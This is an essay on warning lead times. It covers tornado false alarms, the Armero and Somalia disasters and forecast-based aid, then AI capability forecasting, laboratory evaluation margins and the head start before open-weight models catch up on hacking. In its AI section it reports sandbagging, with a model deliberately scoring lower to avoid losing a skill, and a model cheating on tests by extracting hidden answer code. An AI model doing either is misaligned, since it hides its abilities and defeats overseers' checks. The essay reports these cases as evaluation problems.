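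### Fifteen minutes' notice of a tornado

A tornado warning gives people a few minutes to reach a basement or an inside room. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, examined whether those minutes prevent deaths and injuries, using records of tornadoes in the mainland United States from 1986 to 2002. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40 percent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time grew to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer warnings killed more people than tornadoes with no warning.

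The last result depends on five tornadoes, so it is weak evidence that long warnings do harm. Simmons suggests in Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful* that people with more time may try to escape by car, where a tornado is much more likely to kill them than at home. The result could also arise if violent tornadoes get longer warnings because forecasters can anticipate them, but Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that from 1986 to 2011 the average lead time was about 19 minutes for both weak and fairly strong tornadoes. Most people who have shelter can probably reach it within 15 minutes, and more time doesn't help people without shelter.

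### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter tested whether similar tornadoes kill more people in places where more of the warnings are false, as they should if false alarms make people complacent. Using casualty records from 1986 to 2004, they found that when the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The effect appeared however they defined the local area and the period.

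Surveys of what people do after a warning are less consistent. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe weather in their county. Where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower. Yet people had little idea what the ratio was. About 65 percent thought false alarms were very rare or never happened in their area, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false.

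Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states. People were slightly more likely to take action where more warnings were false, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, but the average in their counties was almost 90 percent. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take action, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones.

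These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 80 percent of people take shelter where false alarms are rare and 76 percent where they are common. A survey of a thousand people could easily miss that difference. But the share left exposed would rise from 20 to 24 percent. If only exposed people die, deaths would rise by a fifth, in the middle of the range Simmons and Sutter found.

The county ratios that Lim and colleagues used were also imprecise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The average participant's county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so one more tornado could lower its ratio from 92 to 85 percent.

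However, the link between false alarms and deaths in the casualty records may have another cause, since places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as having more mobile homes. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in 2017. All but one had followed the threat and tried to respond. The exception was a man who had received many warnings of tornadoes that missed him, and who stayed in his recliner while his wife sheltered in the hallway. Many of the others had no safe place to go, and 11 of the 16 people killed were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. The people who died may have behaved differently from the survivors interviewed.

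An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of the places where they happen. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave members of the British public 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons. Participants saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. The researchers randomly assigned people to forecasts of different quality. Over the first nine seasons, an average of 57 percent of one group's warnings were false, compared with 28 percent for a group with accurate forecasts.

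The group with more false alarms spent fewer points on protection after a warning, so there was a cry-wolf effect, but it was small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast. Both groups still spent more when the stated risk was higher. Decisions in an online game are a poor substitute for decisions in a tornado, but this is the cleanest evidence that false alarms cause people to respond modestly less to later warnings.

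### What a false alarm costs

The most obvious harm from false alarms is wasted precaution. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. False alarms accounted for about $2 billion of that. The estimate counts everyone in a warned area, including the many who carried on as normal. If a life is valued at $10 million, sheltering every time would have been worthwhile only if it prevented about 270 deaths a year. Tornadoes were killing about 60 people a year at the time, so it was not necessarily unreasonable to carry on.

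At the time, warnings covered whole counties. In October 2007 the Weather Service began to warn only the area in a storm's path, which is usually much smaller. Each false alarm therefore tended to disrupt fewer people, and Brooks and Correia found no noticeable change in the share of tornadoes that forecasters caught.

False alarms also make people trust the next warning less. Carnation, a town in Washington State, has a siren to tell residents to flee if a dam upstream fails, and it has gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that she would panic if it sounded again, but would wait to find out whether the danger was real. Agencies can limit the loss of trust by explaining what went wrong, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023).

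False alarms also pressure forecasters to issue fewer warnings. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, official reviews called for fewer false alarms. The Weather Service had warned of 70 percent of that year's tornadoes before they touched down. From 2013 to 2016 it warned of only about half. Average lead time also fell, from about 19 minutes before 2012 to 16 minutes in the five years after.

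Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, and had not become less skilful. Shorter warning periods contributed to the change. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not faced the same criticism, hardly changed. Brooks and Correia calculate that when about three in four warnings are false, reducing the false-alarm ratio by one percentage point lowers the hit rate by about two points.

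Whether this was a mistake depends on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, which researchers dispute. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead time affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other. Simmons defends the stricter standard in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. If Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms hardly affect behaviour, the Weather Service gave up warnings for little benefit beyond fewer wasted hours. Most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak, which limits the harm.

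### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Sheltering from a tornado doesn't stop it, so forecasters can check afterwards whether a warning was right. Famine warnings are harder to score, because aid can prevent the famine and make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose analysts issue ten famine warnings, and six of those famines would happen without aid. Aid prevents five of the six. The record then shows one famine and nine apparent false alarms, a false-alarm ratio of 90 percent, when the true ratio is 40 percent.

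In September 2022, analysts projected famine in two districts of Somalia before the end of the year. Donors sent far more aid, and no official body ever declared a famine. But the danger was real, as researchers later estimated that the drought caused about 43,000 extra deaths in Somalia that year.

Anyone whose prediction fails can misuse this argument by saying that the warning worked. One check is to look at places that did not prepare. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent about $300 billion or more repairing software that might misread the new date. Very little failed, partly because of the repairs. But countries that did much less work also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

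Another check is to forecast the hazard separately from the harm. Analysts can then test a forecast of failed rains even if aid prevents the famine. Similarly, an evaluator can show that an AI model finds serious software flaws by using it to find some and reporting them. If the software's owners then fix the flaws, the absence of attacks does not mean the evaluator was wrong.

### Armero had a map but no order to leave

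Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. On the night of 13 November 1985, a fairly small eruption melted about a tenth of its ice. The water picked up ash and rock and formed lahars, which are fast mudflows that follow river valleys. About two and a half hours later they reached Armero, a town 45 km away, and killed more than 20,000 of its roughly 29,000 people.

Geologists had foreseen almost exactly this. The volcano had been restless for a year, and Colombia's geological institute had drawn a preliminary risk map that showed Armero in the path of lahars. The map was ready on 7 October, according to the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body. National and regional officials had it five weeks before the eruption, and a newspaper printed a version of it. Scientific American's *November 13, 1985 The Nevado del Ruiz Lahars* reports that officials had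 also heard that the town stood on the deposits of a lahar from 1845.

The scientists' advice was often vague and contradictory, according to USGS, and the government was preoccupied with political violence. A week before the eruption, guerrillas had seized the supreme court building in Bogotá. Officials had started work on hazard maps and evacuation plans, but mostly overlooked Armero. The town's emergency plan was due for review two days after the eruption.

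On the last afternoon, ash fell on the town. Regional officials discussed an evacuation while messages on local radio told people to stay calm. Once the lahars were on their way, officials tried to contact the town, but most residents never received an order to leave. Many could have walked to higher ground before the lahars arrived.

Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, blames the disaster on "misjudgment, indecision and bureaucratic shortsightedness" rather than bad luck or poor technology. The authorities did not want to pay for an evacuation that might prove unnecessary, so they waited for a certainty that scientists could offer only at the last minute, if at all.

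By a rough calculation, evacuating the whole town for a month was worthwhile if the chance of a deadly lahar in that month was above about 1 percent. If each night away from home had cost $20 per person, the evacuation would have cost about $17 million. Saving 20,000 people is worth $2 billion at $100,000 per life, which is near the middle of the range that Hallegatte used for developing countries. The chance of a deadly lahar was probably well above 1 percent, since a smaller eruption in September had already sent a lahar down one of the valleys.

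Afterwards, Colombia set up a national disaster organisation, and two American agencies created a team to help other countries monitor their volcanoes. When another Colombian volcano, Nevado del Huila, erupted in 2007, officials safely evacuated 4,000 people, according to EARTH Magazine's *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

Aid donors had most of a year's notice of the famine in Somalia, compared with the weeks that officials at Armero had to act on the map. The main warnings came from FEWS NET, a US government-funded famine-forecasting network, and from a United Nations food security unit.

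| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | Forecasters warn that a La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific, is likely to bring drought |
| November 2010 | Warnings become more urgent, while the UN asks donors for $529 million for Somalia, less than the year before |
| December 2010 | A regional food security group calls for action before the crisis develops |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of famine in parts of the south if the next rains fail |
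| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas, and donations then rise sharply |

Most of the money came eleven months after the first warning and four months after FEWS NET had named famine as a possibility. The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that the crisis killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. UN officials often say that half the victims had died before the declaration.

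Checchi and Robinson found that about 30,000 people a month died between May and October 2011. Deaths stayed high for some three months after the declaration, while agencies bought food and got it to people. If help always takes that long, donors would have had to pay by about February to prevent the deaths in May. The March warning, the first to mention famine so directly, came too late for that, and only the less certain forecasts of 2010 left enough time.

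Acting on those forecasts would also have been cheaper. Oxfam and Save the Children reported in 2012 that bringing water by lorry to 80,000 people in Ethiopia for five months cost more than $3 million, while preparing water sources there before the drought would have cost $900,000. By the cost-loss rule, the early work was worthwhile if the chance of needing the lorries was above about 30 percent.

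More money would not have saved everyone. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled many aid agencies, including the UN's World Food Programme. Food prices had also risen steeply. But once agencies had funds, they reached many more people, some through cash payments for buying food from local traders.

### Why correct warnings go unused

In both disasters the forecasts were good enough to act on. What stopped people from acting was mostly the way their institutions worked.

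At Armero, nobody clearly had the authority to order an evacuation. A warning had to pass from scientists to emergency officials, who had to decide who was in danger and what those people should do. The National Academies point out that every stage of such a process involves uncertainty about what the science means and how to respond. Armero's officials waited for the regional government, which waited for the national government. In Somalia, the transitional government had no control over the famine areas.

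Officials with the authority to act on a warning may still fear blame for doing so. In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved more than 70,000 people away from a volcano for months, but the large eruption they feared never came. An official who orders such an evacuation is held responsible for the lost wages and closed shops, while the people it might save do not know who they are. For aid agencies in Somalia, the risk was legal. They could be prosecuted if al-Shabaab seized their food, because the United States had listed the group as a terrorist organisation. American aid to Somalia fell by almost 90% in the years before the famine.

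Donors also wanted proof of harm. The UN and its partners declare a famine only when they have evidence of extreme hunger and malnutrition, and of at least two deaths a day for every 10,000 people. This is a sensible way to define a famine, but a bad trigger for aid meant to prevent one, because donors who wait for it give money only after people have started to die in large numbers.

Finally, a warning may not tell people what to do. This was a serious failing at Armero, where residents heard that the volcano was dangerous but were not told to go uphill when ash fell or the river rose. It explains less of the failure in Somalia, where the regional group had asked for early action by December.

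More accurate forecasts would ease the fear of blame and help meet the demand for proof, but only if they were accurate early enough. They would not give a mayor legal powers.

### Agreeing on the money in advance

Aid agencies have tried to remove these obstacles by making the decision before the warning comes. Under forecast-based financing, which the Red Cross pioneered, an agency and its donors agree on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a budget. They also accept in advance that some payments will follow false alarms, so no official has to take the blame when that happens. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the money goes out without further debate.

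The World Food Programme used such a plan in Bangladesh in July 2020. When forecasts showed severe flooding on the Jamuna river, it sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues compared recipients with similar households that had received nothing. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed more cheaply.

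This shows that the payments helped, but not how much of the benefit came from paying early, since poor households gain from $53 at any time. A trial in north-east Nigeria by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, tested the effect of timing more directly by giving some households cash before the 2022 floods and others cash afterwards. Those paid early took more precautions, as the theory predicts, because money that comes after a flood can't pay for moving livestock or harvesting early.

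The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated that early help for farmers and herders returned about $2.50 for every dollar spent in Madagascar and $7 in Mongolia. These figures come from particular droughts and winters, and depend on assumptions about what families would have lost without it. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* warns that the field is prone to bold claims based on statistics repeated without their source or context.

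Ethiopia suffered the same drought as Somalia in 2011 but avoided a famine, partly because it had a working state and partly because it had arranged emergency money in advance. It already had a programme that paid poor households cash or food, with a reserve for emergencies. The government used the reserve to give 6.5 million recipients three more months of support and to add 3.1 million people. It released the money in response to needs assessments, not a forecast.

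A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse by letting everyone assume the problem is solved. Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance before the 2015–16 season. Drought then left more than six million people short of food, but the insurer's computer model put the number affected at about 20,000, too few for a payment. The model was set up for a slower-maturing type of maize than farmers were growing. After a review the insurer paid $8 million, months after Malawi needed it.

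The World Bank made a different mistake with a pandemic fund it launched in 2017. Investors stood to lose money if the fund paid out, and its rules allowed a payout only after an outbreak had lasted at least twelve weeks and killed people in several countries. The fund released $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

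## How AI warnings arise and how much time they give

A plan that releases money when a warning arrives works only if the warning comes early enough, and for the World Bank's pandemic fund it came too late. Warning of a dangerous AI capability can come at three points: when forecasters predict it before any model has it, when a laboratory finds it in an unreleased model, and when a developer releases a closed model that has it. People can use a closed model only through its developer. An open-weight model will probably match it some months later, and then anyone can download the parameters, run the model and modify it.

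| Interval | Who gets the warning | What they can do | Recent length |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a forecast to the capability's arrival | Anyone who reads the forecast | Slow work, such as replacing old software, building vaccine plants or passing laws | From years to less than zero |
| From detection in a laboratory to release | The developer, outside testers and chosen partners | Add safeguards, delay the release, repair flaws the model has found | Two weeks in one recent case |
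| From a closed model to an open-weight one | Everyone | Use the closed model for defence while its developer can still block misuse | About 4 to 7 months for hacking |

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to measure it in successive models and extend the trend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a quantity called the time horizon, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 percent. This time reflects how difficult a task the model can manage. The model itself usually finishes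 several times faster than a person would.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a forecaster needs only the current level, the target and the doubling time:

time until arrival = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. For a model to manage tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, which is 7.5 times as long, the horizon would have to double 2.9 times. How soon that happens depends on the doubling time, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three, each for a trend with a different starting point.

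| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast date for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The date forecast from the longest trend was at least seven months too late, while the other two forecasts came close. The comparison is rough because METR has since added longer tasks to its tests. In January a forecaster could have defended any of the three trends, since the longest uses the most data and the shortest best reflects how companies now train their models.

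The starting level is uncertain too. METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. On the 131-day trend, that uncertainty alone puts the date anywhere between July 2026 and April 2027.

Models also get harder to measure as they improve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January tests take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports the same difficulty with newer models. Forecasters therefore have the worst data on the most capable models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

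### Asking experts, and how their forecasts fared

Some capabilities have no trend to extend. For example, nobody has a long series of measurements of how well AI helps novices to make a pathogen. Researchers can instead use expert elicitation, in which they ask experts for a date or a probability and combine the answers, usually by taking the median. It works best when the question is precise enough for the organisers to check later who was right.

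In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for a gold medal. Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, when this would happen. The experts' median answer was 2030, and they gave it an 8.6 percent chance of happening by 2025. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and they gave it a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025.

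Other forecasts of AI's mathematical ability also predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13 percent, but it was 50 percent, close to what they had expected for 2025.

A forecast that predicts a capability later than it arrives gives negative lead time. Anyone who had planned to be ready for an AI Olympiad medal by 2030, the experts' date, would have been about five years too late. That error is harmless for a medal, but the same error about a dangerous capability could be worse than no forecast if it persuaded people to put off work they would otherwise have done.

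But a median date leaves out much of what the forecasters believed. Under the cost-loss rule, an 8.6 percent chance justified being ready by 2025 for anyone whose preparations cost less than 8.6 percent of the avoidable loss.

AI models have gained hacking abilities months, rather than years, earlier than forecast. In November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a dangerous capability is three doublings away, the first estimate implies 24 months of notice and the second about 14. A hospital group that needs 18 months to replace its old systems would finish six months before the capability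 arrives under the first estimate, but four months after under the second.

Individual models can also arrive well ahead of a trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend. Even specialists can underestimate progress. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that Cotra, who works at METR, revised her predictions for 2026 after one month because she had underestimated software agents.

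Some forecasts have been too early. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, predicted that models would score 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, by that summer. The best score was about 75 percent, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Several carmakers also promised self-driving cars by about 2020. The published record is mixed, but forecasters have more often expected the abilities that language models have gained since 2021 to arrive later than they did. An early forecast wastes some money on precautions that could have waited, but a late one can mean that none of the avoidable loss is prevented.

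### How a laboratory's tests turn into months of notice

Evaluators avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models that already exist. A laboratory first decides what level of ability would be dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. It then sets an alert at a lower level, so it has time to prepare before a later model reaches the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin. The laboratory tests its models at intervals as they improve.

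Suppose the laboratory treats a 40-hour time horizon on hacking tasks as dangerous and sets the alert at 10 hours. The horizon has to double twice to go from 10 hours to 40, which takes 8.6 months if it doubles every 131 days. Running a test and checking the results takes about half a month, so the laboratory gets 8.1 months of notice if its models pass 10 hours just before a test. If it tests every three months and the models pass 10 hours just after a test, it gets 5.1 months.

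| Doubling time | Safety margin | Time between tests | Notice, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 days | Fourfold | 3 months | 5.1 to 8.1 |
| 89 days | Fourfold | 3 months | 2.3 to 5.3 |
| 89 days | Fourfold | 6 months | −0.7 to 5.3 |
| 89 days | Twofold | 3 months | −0.6 to 2.4 |

In the last two rows, the laboratory may discover the capability only after its models have become dangerous. The laboratory could widen the margin, but then the alert would go off for more models that are still far from dangerous.

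Anthropic used numbers of this kind in its first safety policy, in 2023. It measured progress by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The policy set a sixfold margin and required a test after every fourfold increase, and also every three months. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold margin would last a little over nine months. A laboratory that tested only after each fourfold increase could use up seven of those months between two tests, so the quarterly test was important.

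These calculations assume that ability grows smoothly, but it rises in steps as laboratories finish new models. With a doubling time of 89 days, a fourfold margin between the alert level and the dangerous level equals less than six months of progress. A model seven months ahead of the trend could pass both levels at once, so the laboratory would get no warning.

The laboratory then decides how long to wait before releasing the model and whom to tell in the meantime. Google DeepMind gave its partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public 13 days later, on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. METR says that measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, so an outside test could take up an entire interval of that length. METR also lacks the staff to test every important model. In spring 2026 it had not published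 a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models at hacking.

Outside testers may not be free to warn anyone except the developer. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. A hospital or a bank usually won't learn the results of such a test until the day of the release or later, unless the developer tells it sooner.

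### Missed capabilities and false alarms

An evaluation can miss a capability because the testers let the model process too little text. Lyptus Research, a group that measures hacking ability, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with two limits on the amount of text. Its time horizon was 3.1 hours with two million tokens, or fragments of words, and 10.5 hours with ten million, The Decoder reports. Lyptus estimated that time horizons double every 5.7 months, so a laboratory that tested only with the smaller limit would overestimate its warning time by about ten months.

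The software that connects a model to its tools makes a smaller difference. When METR changed its testing software, the measured horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes. New tools can also appear after a test, so a model that was safe at release may become dangerous later without any change to its parameters.

Some models deliberately do worse on tests. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a multiplication test fell from 99 to 34 percent when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skill. A low score can therefore be poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The researchers planted the information for the model to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

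Cheating also makes a model's capabilities harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that is good at finding ways around obstacles, while counting them as successes may overrate its ability to do the work.

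False alarms arise when a high test score doesn't carry over to real harm. METR's tasks tend to have clear instructions and results a computer can mark, more than most real jobs do. Models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. AISI tests hacking on simulated networks where no staff try to stop the intruder and a model loses no points for triggering security alerts.

A test may also cover only one step of an attack. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) describes a flaw in the Firefox browser that an open-weight model learned to exploit. To steal files this way, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

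In early October, Lambert argued that the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if its parameters had leaked in April. By then GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that he considered comparable, had been public for more than a month without obvious disaster. On 30 October, after a run of serious software flaws had come to light, he mostly stood by the argument but conceded that "fine" might understate the cost and disruption. But defenders had known about Mythos Preview for months before GLM-5.3 appeared, so the lack of obvious disaster after its release is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had got the same ability in April.

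### How far open-weight models lag behind

The most detailed official measurement of the open-weight gap is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that had performed about as well. It concluded that the gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

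The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. They range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

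The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. In one, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little shorter.

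Epoch AI estimates from its hacking index that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by 6 to 7 months. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That falls between the scores of the best closed models in March (GPT-5.4, 157) and April (GPT-5.5, 162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The two estimates differ partly because AISI compares release dates, whereas Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counts back from October. GLM-5.3 was available by 17 September, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of it. The gap at its release was therefore at least a month shorter than Barry's estimate, and within AISI's range.

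Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of general ability to show how the measured gap between an open model and a closed one can grow after release. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score. A month later the measured gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. Defenders should measure their head start by the gap at release, because it ends on the day the parameters become public.

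| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3, counted back from October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | Several leading models, 2024–2026 | About 2–6 months |

The evidence conflicts on whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap in general ability averaged four months, shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which it judged to be four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall.

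In July AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. It took them about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that an open-weight model from November performed about as well as a closed one from June, on networks with better security than before. Even so, the gap depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models, and it would grow quickly if they stopped.

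The whole head start is usually somewhat longer than the gap, because laboratories have a model for some time before they release it. But during that time, mostly the developer's own staff and partners know about it.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Her suggestions include helping power and water companies improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

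Toner's argument rests on the rapidly falling price of reaching any fixed level of AI ability, even as the price of training the most advanced model keeps rising. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that wanted to keep a fixed ability out of everyone's hands would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner argues that such controls would become oppressive and ineffective, so it is better to delay the spread and use that time to prepare.

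She thinks developers could lengthen the buffer by holding back open-weight releases of the most capable models, and researchers could do so by getting better at forecasting particular dangers, so that preparation starts sooner. In terms of the three intervals, a good forecast adds its lead time to the buffer. If the forecast comes too late, the buffer starts only when somebody detects the capability in a model.

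Bernardi and colleagues describe how people could use the warning time. They divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Adaptation can take the form of avoidance, defence or remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean agreements between countries to prosecute hackers, which would make an attack less likely. Defence could mean better tools for blocking intruders, and remedy could mean spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

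In the cost-loss model, avoidance lowers the probability of the event, while defence and remedy increase the part of the loss that people can prevent. Remedies depend least on the date of a forecast. For example, spare electrical transformers help after an attack whether or not anyone foresaw how the attackers would get in, and they also help after a storm.

The main objection is that the buffer is too short for the defenders who need it most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, finds that Mythos Preview and its successors have sped up the discovery of software flaws without speeding up repairs. If so, defenders spend part of the buffer finding more flaws rather than fixing them. Uren (2026) argued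 in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models were already too close to Mythos for limits on access to achieve much.

Toner accepts some of this. She writes that a buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several dangers arrive at once, and that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

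Some attackers won't have to wait for an open-weight model. Bernardi and colleagues point out that attackers may steal a closed model and that users can often bypass its safeguards with prompts. A well-funded government could also train its own model. Defenders facing such attackers have less lead time than the open-weight gap, and may have none.

Most of the objections are about how fast defenders can work, and they apply less to tasks that take weeks. A company can install an existing software update within a gap of 4 to 7 months. The hospital group that needs 18 months to replace its systems can't wait until a laboratory detects the danger or a closed model demonstrates it. It would have to start at least a year earlier, based on a forecast that might be wrong by that much.

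## Cyber security in 2026: what a five-month head start bought

In 2026 defenders had a chance to use a head start of a few months. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. At the end of August the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with nearly the same ability, so the head start lasted a little under five months.

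Defenders used the five-month head start to find far more flaws than they could fix. Large firms with access disclosed about twice as many flaws in their products as they otherwise would have, usually with a fix. It is still unclear whether this has reduced the damage attackers do, partly because the best study mostly covers the months before attackers could download such a model.

### Who got the head start

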